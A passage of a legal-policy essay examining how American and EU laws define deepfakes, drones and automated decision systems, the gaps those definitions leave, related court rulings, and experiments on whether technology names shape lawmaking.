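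In 2026 the New York City Council went beyond disclosure. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* describes a measure that bans companies from using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods or services. As described, the ban depends on how a company uses the data, so a shop assistant who looked up a customer's file and raised the price by hand could also violate it.

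## "Deepfake": defined by technique, by realism or by harm

The word "deepfake" joins the name of a technique, deep learning, to an effect, fakery. A faked image can do harm without advanced software, just as Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people with simple arithmetic. Some laws test for the software used to make an image, others test whether the image would fool a reasonable person, and a few list what it must show. The choice of test determines whether a law covers a nude edited by hand, a fake with a warning label, or a replica that an actor agreed to.

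### From a Reddit username to the statute book

In 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which celebrities' faces replaced the performers'. The name came from deep learning, a kind of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple processing units. The first deepfakes mostly came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), according to *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms* (Mohlin, 2025), a survey of American criminal laws on fake intimate images. One part of a GAN generates fakes, and the other classifies pictures as real or fake. The first part improves until the second can no longer distinguish the two. The leading image generators now use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture.

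The word soon spread to still images, cloned voices and politics. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) describes deepfakes broadly as "digital impersonation". By 2019 Texas had a law against "deep fake" videos intended to influence elections. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) cites a count of 122 new American deepfake laws between January 2023 and May 2025, out of several hundred proposals. Mohlin lists 22 states with criminal laws on fake intimate images and calls the list incomplete. By late 2025 at least 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections. These laws differ widely, and there are no federal rules on AI in elections, as Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

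Legislators and lobby groups have also promoted several other terms, which overlap with "deepfake" but emphasise different things:

| Term | Usual meaning | Difference from "deepfake" |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Anything people create or alter by artificial means, including film effects | Need not show a person or fool anyone |
| Digital replica | A realistic computer-made copy of someone's voice or appearance | Common in entertainment law, where the person may have agreed and been paid |
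| Digital forgery | In federal bills, a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable person | Covers only sexual or nude images, and implies wrongdoing |
| Cheapfake or shallowfake | A fake made with ordinary editing, such as slowing a video down | Involves no machine learning |

### What the definitions test for

Most deepfake laws combine several criteria. The wording below comes from state laws quoted in *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms* (Mohlin, Rothman and Williams, 2024).

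| Criterion | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Delaware: "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology" | Fakes made by older or newer methods |
| Source material | Virginia: a person "whose image was used in creating, adapting, or modifying" the fake | A likeness made without any picture of the victim |
| Realism | California: "would cause a reasonable person to believe the image is an authentic image" | Crude, absurd or labelled fakes |
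| Intent | Hawaii: "with intent to harm substantially the depicted person" | Fakes by people who say they admire the victim |
| Sexual content | Florida: "computer-generated nude body parts as the nude body parts of the identifiable person" | Fake endorsements, and voice clones used for fraud |
| Lack of consent | Tennessee: "with knowledge that use of the voice or likeness was not authorized" | Uses that a record company or agent approved without asking the person |

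Williams found that several states' laws on intimate deepfakes mention "artificial intelligence" but that very few define it. One likely reason is that a precise definition could be out of date within months. The omission matters little in a law like Indiana's, which lists AI alongside computer programs, applications and "other digital editing tools", because ordinary editing software is covered whether or not it counts as AI. It matters much more when a law covers only AI.

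Delaware's law has the opposite problem because it names one specific technique, GANs, which are no longer the leading method. The law would cover most new fakes only if they count as "other digital technology". Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words next to it, and Mohlin thinks a court could limit this one to deep learning, which would cover diffusion models but exclude a nude edited in Photoshop. A court could also take the phrase at face value and apply it to anything made on a computer, since "digital technology" is an odd way to say "deep learning".

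### Fakes that the laws missed

Patrick Carey of Long Island put the faces of former classmates onto pornographic videos. He posted the videos with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers, and encouraged strangers to contact them. More than a dozen women discovered such videos between 2019 and 2021. New York had no law against faked explicit images of adults, so prosecutors could charge him over the images only because they found one of an underage victim.

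New York's new definition, adopted in 2023, covers an image that someone has altered realistically using pictures of "a person other than the person depicted, or computer-generated images". This fits what Carey did, but it depends on the source material, which differs in other states' laws. Virginia and Iowa require the faker to have used the victim's own image. An abuser who rearranged only the victim's own photographs could therefore break Virginia's law but not New York's, while one who generated a likeness from a written description could break New York's but perhaps not Virginia's. Vermont avoided both gaps by covering images of any person.

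A generator can already make a fake of a celebrity from a written description, because it has learned the face from pictures in its training data. A Virginia court would then have to decide whether training a model on someone's photographs counts as using them to create the fake. Mohlin assumes it does. She also expects future models to produce a convincing likeness of someone who appears nowhere in their training data, which Virginia's law would clearly not cover.

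Texas' 2023 law on sexual deepfakes covered only a "deep fake video", so it did not cover still images, including those that "nudify" apps make from ordinary photographs. Williams wrote in 2024 that if someone turned a woman's Instagram picture into an explicit image, she would probably have a legal remedy in California but not in Texas. Texas has since rewritten the definition.

The old Texas definition was also too broad. It covered any video "created with the intent to deceive" that appeared to show a real person doing something that never happened, and it did not mention software. Mohlin points out that this could describe Kanye West's 2016 music video for "Famous", which showed realistic nude wax figures of celebrities lying in a bed. People would not ordinarily call wax figures a deepfake, and she thinks a court might have used the ordinary meaning to narrow the definition.

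The Supreme Court did something similar in *Bond v. United States* (2014), one of the cases she cites. It held that a law on chemical weapons did not cover a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car, although the law's definition seemed broad enough to include her conduct. A popular label can restrict a law's scope even when drafters have carefully defined the label more broadly.

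Requirements about intent leave a different gap. Williams reports that many people who make sexual fakes of South Korean pop stars say they admire the women. Hawaii's law might not cover these people, even though the women suffer the same harm.

Election laws can also miss fakes made without AI. In 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. A 2024 Florida law requires disclaimers on certain misleading political advertisements, but only if their makers used generative AI. An advertisement with a clip slowed without AI would not need one, though it could mislead voters as much as an AI-made video.

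### "Digital forgery" and the problem of labels

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the abuse of intimate images, advised lawmakers to use "sexually explicit digital forgeries" instead of "deepfake". Its director, the law professor Mary Anne Franks, said the group tries not to use "terminology created by perpetrators of abuse" and prefers words that convey the harm. A shorter version of the recommended term appeared in the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue, which the Senate passed in July 2024. Williams found it unclear whether avoiding "deepfake" would give prosecutors any legal advantage.

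The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers a broad list of techniques that includes software, so an intimate image edited by hand in Photoshop can count if it shows an identifiable individual. A reasonable person viewing the image as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that individual. When the victim is an adult, a prosecutor must prove that the victim did not consent and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. Someone who published a fake out of supposed admiration can therefore still be guilty if it caused harm.

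The realism test leaves open whether labelling an image as fake protects its publisher. The DEFIANCE Act provided that a label makes no difference. Mohlin notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act copied the definition but left out that provision, and concludes that it probably allows a disclaimer as a defence. This is plausible, but it may depend on where the disclaimer is. A watermark across the picture is part of what a viewer sees, while a caption in a separate post is not obviously part of the image. State laws are clearer. Louisiana excludes fakes that carry a clear disclosure throughout, and Florida expressly rules out the defence.

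In January 2024 sexual images of Taylor Swift, probably made with a free Microsoft image generator, drew more than 45 million views on X. Many showed her in implausible settings, and it is unlikely that most viewers thought the events had happened. Mohlin argues that the harm does not depend on belief, because victims suffer humiliation and a loss of control over their bodies even when everyone knows the images are fake. She thinks some states created a problem by using almost the same definition for intimate images as for election deepfakes, which have to convince people in order to mislead voters.

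The federal wording may still cover such images. If a court asked whether the picture looks like a photograph of Swift, not whether the scene is believable, an image of her in an absurd place could be "indistinguishable" from a real photograph. But the word "forgery" does not support this reading, since a forged banknote or signature works only if somebody accepts it as real. The advocates chose the word to emphasise the wrong done to victims, though it also suggests deception.

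Mohlin would keep a looser requirement that the depiction be realistic and drop the requirement that anyone could believe it. Her models are the Florida and Minnesota laws, which list what the image must show: another person's nude body or a computer-generated one presented as the victim's, or the victim in a sexual act that never took place. The word "realistic" is meant to exclude cartoons. Indiana's law has no such limit, and she argues that it could criminalize a digital version of David Levine's 1984 caricature of Henry Kissinger having sex with a figure whose head is a globe.

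Even a law that defines deepfakes well may go unenforced. Rothman reports that a federal judge in Texas suggested in 2026 that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post, may prevent victims from holding platforms liable under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that victims should be able to sue the companies that make image generators, because their users are hard to trace and can rarely pay damages.

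### California's election laws in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. It used an AI copy of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video. In September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

The first law, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain "materially deceptive" election content. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the ban applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it. Content was materially deceptive if someone had digitally created or altered it so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation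 or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Some of his reasons concerned the definition. He found the law unconstitutionally vague. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls' own lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the state could not say whether Kohls' video was illegal, and the judge saw no workable standard for harm to a candidate's prospects. The law also covered content that was only likely to cause harm, so it could punish speech that had harmed nobody.

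The law's treatment of parody was also confusing. A parody that no reasonable person would believe should fall outside the definition and so need no disclaimer. But the law seemed to require one for parody anyway, and the required lettering was so large that, according to Kohls' lawyers, it would not have fitted on his videos.

Other reasons would have applied however precisely California had defined a deepfake:

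- The law punished false content that hurt a candidate but not false content that helped one, which made it discriminate by viewpoint.
- It let anyone who received the content sue, not only the people it harmed.
- Forcing a humorist to add a disclaimer would "kill the joke".
- California had not shown that less restrictive methods, such as fact-checking and existing laws on defamation, would fail.

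The state compared its law to laws against fraud, but fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. The Supreme Court had also ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the Constitution protects some deliberate lies. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025) describes a brief in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center defended the law. The center compared the law to laws against impersonating officials but conceded that the deepfake law "sweeps more broadly".

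Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in preventing voters from being deceived. New Hampshire voters had received a call in which a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the 2024 primary. Mendez suggested that a narrower law might survive, such as one limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote. That law could cover the fake Biden call but not Kohls' parody, whatever software either used. The reasonable-person test was probably not the main problem, since California's criminal law on intimate fakes uses nearly the same test.

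The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive election content. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, so the ruling did not depend on the law's definition. California appealed in September 2025. The arguments that MediaPost and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describe concern AB 2655. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the appeal was apparently still undecided in early December.

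Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, also challenged Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes. That law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and it has no special rule for parody. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls faced no real threat of prosecution, because he labelled his videos as parody and so no reasonable person would believe them. She also found that Franson had waited too long to sue. Kohls and Franson appealed, and X brought its own challenge in April 2025. The ruling leaves open whether the law is constitutional, but it suggests that a realism test can protect parody better by itself than with a disclaimer rule added.

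In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that another new election law on AI deepfakes violates the First Amendment, siding with a political action committee accused of breaking it (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

### Phone cameras and the EU's labelling duty

The EU's AI Act requires people to label deepfakes but does not ban them in general. It defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video made or altered with AI that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appears authentic. A fake photograph of an explosion can therefore count even if nobody is in it, while most American laws cover only depictions of people.

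The Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output, including text, in a form that software can detect. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must tell viewers that the content is artificial, although works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a discreet notice. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

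The labelling duty does not cover fakes made without AI or people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore has no duty to label it, though a label would do little to help the classmate. Other rules have to address that harm, including the Act's own recent ban on "nudification" apps.

*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) tests the Act's wording on ordinary photography. Every digital camera alters what its sensor records by filling in missing colours, removing random specks and sharpening edges, and many phones now use AI for some of this work. In 2023 a Reddit user showed that some Samsung phones added detail to pictures of the Moon. When the user photographed a picture of the Moon on a computer screen, the phone produced craters that its camera could not have captured.

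Meding and Sorge argue that an enhanced photograph of the real Moon is not normally a deep fake, because it shows the Moon more or less as it is. The photograph of the screen is different, because the phone misidentified something else as the Moon and enhanced it. The same processing can therefore produce an authentic picture or a deep fake, depending on what is in front of the camera, which the phone's maker cannot know in advance.

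Google's "Best Take" feature is harder to classify. It takes several group photographs over about ten seconds and can replace a frown in one with the same person's smile from another. Most people would accept the result as a fair record of a family party. But Meding and Sorge imagine someone who stops smiling because the others have laughed at a joke made at that person's expense. The edited picture would show the person enjoying a moment they did not enjoy, and could well be a deep fake.

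The marking duty exempts tools that assist with "standard editing", a term the Act does not define. Panoramas also combine several photographs, and few people would object to them. Meding and Sorge think Best Take goes beyond standard editing because it changes a facial expression, but expect that courts can settle such cases.

They are more worried about another exception, for systems that do not substantially alter "the input data" or its meaning. They made two edited copies of one photograph, adding a pistol to one and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. Both edits changed the pixels by the same average amount. If a small change to the data is enough for an exemption, a provider could avoid marking the picture with the pistol. They recommend keeping only the part about meaning.

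The pistol example shows that counting pixels is a poor test, but the paper's reading of the exception is open to doubt. An exception for systems that do not alter the data "or" its meaning would ordinarily apply only if neither changes. The pistol picture would then not be exempt, because the pistol changes what the picture means. Until a court or the legislature decides, a cautious company has a reason to mark more content than it needs to.

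The labelling and marking duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though the EU gave generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks. In a 20 August column in Techdirt's *deepfakes* section, Mike Masnick criticised the marking duty after Anthropic explained how it was watermarking text from its Claude models. He argued that the EU had aimed at a threat that never really materialised and that the burden would fall on people who use AI properly. The duty he criticised covers all AI output, a much broader category than deep fakes as the law defines them.

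### Was it authorised, and does it deceive?

Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, would sort deepfakes of people by whether the person depicted agreed to the fake and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is authentic. A fake made without permission can harm the person depicted, and a deceptive one can harm everyone else. Neither test depends on the software used. She thinks the law should generally leave a fake alone if it is authorised and does not deceive, as with the younger digital version of Eminem in his "Houdini" video.

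Two voice actors sued the company Lovo, alleging that it had paid them for recordings for research and then sold clones of their voices. Rothman calls a fake "deceptively authorised" if a contract seems to permit it but the person never knowingly approved that use. With an invented person such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", there is nobody to ask for permission, but viewers can still be misled into thinking she exists.

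Rothman uses these questions to criticise the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would create a federal right over digital replicas. The bill does nothing about replicas that deceive the public, and it would allow representatives to license a person's replica without asking that person about each use. It could therefore encourage a market in legally authorised fakes that mislead viewers and that the person depicted never really chose.

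Her approach would make laws more consistent, but it would not remove the constitutional problem in Kohls' case. She argues that laws limited to one context, such as elections, are more likely to fail in court because they leave similar fakes unregulated. A general ban on deceptive fakes would avoid that objection, but it would restrict more speech, and *Alvarez* protects some deliberate lies. She acknowledges that some unauthorised fakes, such as political commentary that fools nobody, should stay legal. A fake can also become deceptive after publication, since a clearly labelled video can lose its label when someone copies it.

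The table applies her questions, the EU labelling duty and the federal definition of a digital forgery to six cases. It assumes the person responsible is acting professionally, so that the EU duty can apply.

| Case | Must the user label it under the EU Act? | Is it a "digital forgery" under the TAKE IT DOWN Act? | Is it unauthorised or deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's speech, slowed to suggest drunkenness | No, if ordinary editing software did it | No, because it is not intimate | Both |
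| A nude edited by hand in Photoshop | No, if the editor used no AI | Yes, if it is convincing enough | Unauthorised, and deceptive if viewers believe it |
| A lookalike actor posing as a celebrity | No | No, unless intimate, and doubtful even then | Unauthorised, and deceptive if viewers believe it |
| An invented person made with AI | Unclear, because she must resemble an existing person | No, because nobody is identifiable | Deceptive if viewers think she is real |
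| A replica made with the person's permission | Yes, if it would appear authentic | Only if intimate, and publishing it with consent is not an offence | Deceptive if nobody discloses it |
| A phone photograph enhanced automatically | Usually not, though a swapped face might count | No, unless the change creates a fake intimate image | Usually neither |

It is unclear whether federal law covers footage of a lookalike, because a camera is literally a "technological means" but the other means it lists involve computers. Minnesota's election law excludes fakes that depend mainly on another person's skill at impersonation. This exempts comedians' impressions, but also a hired double who sets out to fool voters.

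A separate New York law, signed in December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose when they use a digitally created "synthetic performer", such as an invented model wearing a fashion brand's clothes.

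## Did the words cause the gaps?

New York's advertising law uses the term "synthetic performer" instead of "deepfake", but this does not show that the popular word would have given the law a different scope. It is also unclear whether popular words caused the gaps in laws that do use them. Florida's "drone" law does not cover a crewed police plane, and Texas' law on a "deep fake video" did not cover a photograph. Both gaps are consistent with the terms used, but lobbyists or constitutional lawyers could have produced them, and legislators could have picked the terms after deciding what to cover.

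For a popular word to have caused a gap, four things have to be true:

1. The word affects what people, including legislators, notice about a technology.
2. Drafters turn the feature that the word suggests into the defining criterion.
3. That criterion fits the harm badly.
4. With a different word, the law would have had a different scope.

Researchers can use experiments to test what people notice, but it is much harder to test how a different word would have affected a law, because nobody passed that version of the law.

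### Experiments on names for machines

People who sell or criticise drones have long acted as if the name matters. The industry's dislike of "drone" extended to the name of its trade group, which Clifford (2014) noted is the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union explained in *"Drones" vs "UAVs"* (2013) that he and a colleague chose "drones" for a report because people would understand it most directly.

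PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, tested the industry's worry on 877 Americans recruited online in 2014 and 2015. Each participant read a short scenario about an organisation exploring uses for a flying machine. The researchers randomly varied whether the scenario called it a drone, an aerial robot, an unmanned aerial vehicle or an unmanned aerial system. They also varied its purpose, its user and how autonomously it flew.

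On a seven-point scale of support, no other term differed from "drone" by more than 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The drone's purpose mattered far more, with support about 1.4 points lower for security uses, such as looking for crime, than for environmental ones, such as sampling water. According to PytlikZillig and colleagues, an earlier pair of Australian surveys, reported in Clothier, Greer and colleagues' *Risk Perception and the Public Acceptance of Drones* (2015), also found that terminology had little or no effect.

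These results suggest that renaming drones would do little to make them popular, but they are weaker evidence about law. The American participants read a definition of the machine before the scenario, so they did not have to rely on its name. The researchers also measured whether people approved of the machines, not which machines they thought a rule would cover. Someone can approve equally of "drones" and "unmanned aerial vehicles" and still assume that a privacy rule about either doesn't cover helicopters.

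Names for decision-making software seem to have larger effects. For *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms with no further description. The choice of term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 14 percent in how controllable and 11 percent in how complex. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than an "automated system" and less controllable than a "computer program".

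Some of these differences come from the words' meanings, since a computer is easier to picture than an algorithm. The term also had no significant effect on whether participants thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or evaluating job interviews.

In a second experiment, 622 people read one of two stories about a worker. In the factory story, a system told him which machine part to check, and in the phone-call story it evaluated his calls with customers. Participants generally thought the decision fairer, and trusted it more, when the story called the system an "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term in the phone-call story and the worst in the factory story. Answers to a longer set of questions about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of the term. The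 choice of term can matter, but we can't predict its effect in a new setting from this experiment.

### "Beast" and "virus"

Many names for technologies began as metaphors. The word "drone" meant a male bee before it meant an aircraft. Psychologists have argued for years, using crime as their example, over whether a single metaphor can change which policies people prefer.

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a report on rising crime in an invented city. The report called crime a beast for half of the readers and a virus for the other half, and the statistics were identical. Those who read "beast" more often proposed police and prisons, while those who read "virus" more often proposed improving schools and reducing poverty. Hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence. The effect disappeared when participants instead thought of a synonym for "beast"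 or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word had to be part of the report's description of crime. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) describes four follow-up experiments, which added a neutral version of the report that called crime a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor. In two of the experiments, people gave their opinions before and after reading the report, and reading it made them keener on enforcement whichever word it used.

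Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They blamed one of the five answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, which people had rated as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform by 2014. When they reclassified it, they found a small effect in the largest of the four follow-up experiments. Reclassifying answers after seeing the data makes it easier to find an expected result, so a new experiment that offered only street patrols or school reform is better evidence. Christmann and Göhring then repeated the first experiment with German speakers in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016).

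| Experiment | Participants | Share preferring enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 students | 74% after "beast", 56% after "virus" |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one metaphorical word | 253 Americans | 71% after "beast", 54% after "virus" |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 1,026 Americans | No significant difference in the original analysis |
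| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies to choose from | 521 Americans | 61% after "beast", 53% after "virus" |
| Christmann and Göhring, 2016 | 115 German speakers, mostly students | Higher after "beast", but not significantly so under the original way of counting |

The effect is probably real but small. The 2011 paper described it as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment, it was about 8 percentage points, compared with a 22-point difference between the parties.

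*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Metaphors persuaded people more than literal descriptions did, but presenting a whole issue through a metaphor, such as treating an election as a game, worked better than using individual metaphorical words. This suggests that a technology's name matters less than how people present the technology as a whole.

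### Are legislators different?

None of these experiments tested legislators. Legislators have staff, hearings and lobbyists to tell them what a technology does, so a name might affect them less than it affects people answering an online survey. But their expertise may not protect them. In experiments published in 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues found that the framing of a choice strongly affected the risks that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel would take, though the experiments did not vary the name of a technology.

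The direct evidence about American legislators and "drone" is anecdotal. DroneLife (2014) describes a conference where a consultant told Representative Frank LoBiondo that the word made the public think of weapons. LoBiondo agreed and promised to "try to sensitize my colleagues", but he was speaking to an industry audience that had just applauded the complaint, so he may have promised this out of politeness. Vice, by contrast, quotes Senator Jay Rockefeller as finding it "fairly simple" to distinguish military from commercial drones.

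The evidence that words influence legislators' thinking is therefore thin. But a word can affect a law without changing anyone's opinion. If a committee asks for a bill on drones, the lawyer who drafts it has to define "drone", and will naturally look for what separates drones from other aircraft.

### What happens when a definition and a word disagree

A legislature can define a word to mean almost anything. California, for example, defined "common pricing algorithm" broadly enough to include a paper table. If the definition controls the scope, the label should make no difference. Two US Supreme Court decisions show how far this is true.

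In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court case about irritant chemicals on a rival's door, the label "chemical weapon" narrowed the legal definition. Prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond, whose victim got a minor burn, under a 1998 act that implements the treaty against chemical weapons. The act's definition covered almost any chemical that can hurt people or animals, unless the person has a peaceful purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that, under this definition, a parent who considered killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar could be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

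The Court had two main reasons for reading the act more narrowly. First, states normally prosecute local assaults, and the Court wanted a clear sign that Congress meant to take over that work. Second, it held that when a definition's breadth creates ambiguity, courts may consider the ordinary meaning of the defined term, and no ordinary speaker would call what Bond used a chemical weapon.

All nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand, but three rejected this reasoning. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, they thought the term's ordinary meaning was irrelevant because the act defined it explicitly. They would have struck the provision down as unconstitutional. Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's objection that no earlier opinion had let ordinary meaning override an unambiguous definition.

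In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that courts must follow a law's explicit definition of a word even when it differs from ordinary usage. A property company had fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation, defines one as somebody who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Somers had not done so before he was fired, so the Court ruled unanimously that the act's protection did not cover him.

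The two rulings can be reconciled, because the court applied the narrower meaning in both. In *Bond* that was the ordinary meaning, and in *Digital Realty* it was the definition. If courts followed this pattern, a popular word could create a gap in a broad definition but could not close a gap in a narrow one. For example, a judge could decide that a wax figure is not a "deep fake", but could not add crewed planes to Florida's definition of a "drone".

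Two cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and *Bond* depended heavily on the division of power between Congress and the states. A state court interpreting a state's drone law would not have that reason to narrow it. Courts probably narrow a clear definition only occasionally, so most of a label's influence must come earlier, through its effect on the people who write the definition.

Drafters follow the popular name only some of the time. Delaware's deepfake law names the technique behind the first deepfakes, as one would expect if the word guided its drafters. Florida requires a drone to get its lift from aerodynamic forces, a condition that comes from military vocabulary and that the word "drone" doesn't suggest. New York City's hiring law goes further from popular usage by regulating an "automated employment decision tool", a phrase hardly anyone used before the law was written.

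### Other reasons for a bad fit

A criterion that fits one party's aim badly may fit another's well. Texas restricted photography from drones in 2013. PytlikZillig and colleagues trace the law to an incident in which an environmental activist caught a meat-processing plant dumping blood into a river. As a privacy law, it has an obvious gap, because someone in a crewed plane can take the same picture. But it would suit a business that wanted to stop activists with cheap cameras, since few activists can afford a plane.

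The incident also suggests that the gaps may come from novelty rather than language. People tend to name a new machine and pass laws about it at about the same time, because they have just noticed it. Legislators may have ignored helicopters in 2013 because helicopters were old, and might have ignored them even if drones had never acquired a catchy name.

Another explanation for the gaps is convenience. A police officer knows whether an aircraft has a pilot on board, but it is hard to say how much surveillance is too much, and federal judges split eight to seven over Baltimore's planes. A legislature that wants officers to know in advance when they need a warrant has a good reason to base the rule on whether there is a pilot, whatever it calls the aircraft. Similarly, a regulator can read a carmaker's declared automation level on a form, while testing what the car can do would take months.

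Lobbying explains some gaps better than the names do. California's privacy agency kept the term "automated decision-making technology" after businesses complained, but narrowed its definition. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main national hobby organisation, had lobbied for the 2012 exemption for model aircraft, which depended on following such an organisation's guidelines. The terms reflect the group's interests, although the word "model" may have made the exemption sound harmless.

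An agency's limited powers can also restrict a rule's scope. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, so it could regulate drones only by treating them as aircraft. Limited powers don't explain the scope of Florida's law, because the legislature can decide when its own police need a warrant, whatever they fly. They also don't seem to explain why the Federal Communications Commission's import ban at first left out wheeled robots. The commission later added a category for them, so it apparently had the power to include them and left them out because of the definition it had borrowed.

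Constitutional limits matter most for deepfakes. American courts protect parody and much other political speech, so a drafter has good reason to cover only fakes that people might believe. That reason is weaker for intimate images. The supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing authentic intimate images without consent, even though these deceive nobody. But those courts relied largely on privacy, and a fake that nobody believes reveals nothing private. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the realism test in a law on intimate fakes, whatever the law calls them.

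### The same technology under another name

Comparing places that used different words gives a rough idea of what would have happened if a law had used another term. Virginia requires police to get a warrant in most cases before using an "unmanned aircraft system". Like Florida's law on "drones", this leaves out crewed planes. But "unmanned" refers to the missing pilot even more plainly than "drone" does, so the two states used different words that suggest the same feature.

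California is a more informative case because legislators who were worried about drones could evidently write a rule that was not limited to them. PytlikZillig and colleagues link the state's limits on drones over private property to worries about photographers flying them near celebrities' homes. In 2015 the legislature responded by extending an existing privacy law to people who enter the airspace above someone's land without permission to record private activities. The provision does not mention drones, so it could also apply to a photographer in a low helicopter.

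Changing the vocabulary made less difference for automated driving. Uber found a gap in a 2012 California law that used the word "autonomous" and did not mention automation levels. Britain's "self-driving test" doesn't use levels either, but a manufacturer can still stay out of the scheme by not applying.

The EU's data protection law can cover automated decisions made with a formula like Robodebt's, but its AI Act does not. Langer and colleagues note that the data protection law refers to "automated means". This difference in wording may explain the difference in coverage, but the 2021 draft of the AI Act also used "artificial intelligence" and had a broader scope.

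However, the stated reason for the change suggests that the word "AI" influenced it. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its version in December 2022, it said it had narrowed the definition to distinguish AI from simpler software. Legislators writing a law about automated decisions would have had no reason to exclude simpler software, though businesses would still have had reasons to ask them to.

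Minnesota's law on sexual deepfakes uses the term "deep fake", and Florida's uses "altered sexual depiction". Both laws list nearly the same kinds of image, so drafters who start from the popular word can still define the offence by what the image shows.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a word. The places also differ in their courts, lobbies and politics, and they copy definitions from one another, so ten similar state laws may reflect only one drafting decision. Legislators who already want a broad law may choose a neutral term for that reason, so the intended scope would have determined the word. A better test would be to give professional drafters the same account of a harm, vary only the name of the technology, and compare the definitions they write.

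### How strong the case is for each word

The case that the word **"drone"** caused the gaps is weak. The word suggests an aircraft without a pilot, but lawmakers could have focused on the missing pilot anyway, because it made the aircraft cheap and new and is easy to check. States that wrote "unmanned aircraft" left the same main gap. The word may have kept attention on the machine instead of on surveillance, but there is no good evidence that the machine would have attracted less attention under another name.

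The popular vocabulary of driving automation had even less effect on who needs a permit. Uber based its argument on the wording of a definition, and Tesla based its argument on SAE's technical scale. California's trouble with that scale is good evidence that borrowing definitions is dangerous, but not that popular names are.

**"Algorithm"** probably caused almost none of the gaps in laws on automated decisions, since drafters mostly avoided the word. Lobbying and the difficulty of measuring human involvement explain more. The case that the wording caused a gap is much stronger for "artificial intelligence", because European legislators narrowed its definition partly to match what they thought the term should mean. As a result, a future Robodebt would probably escape the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

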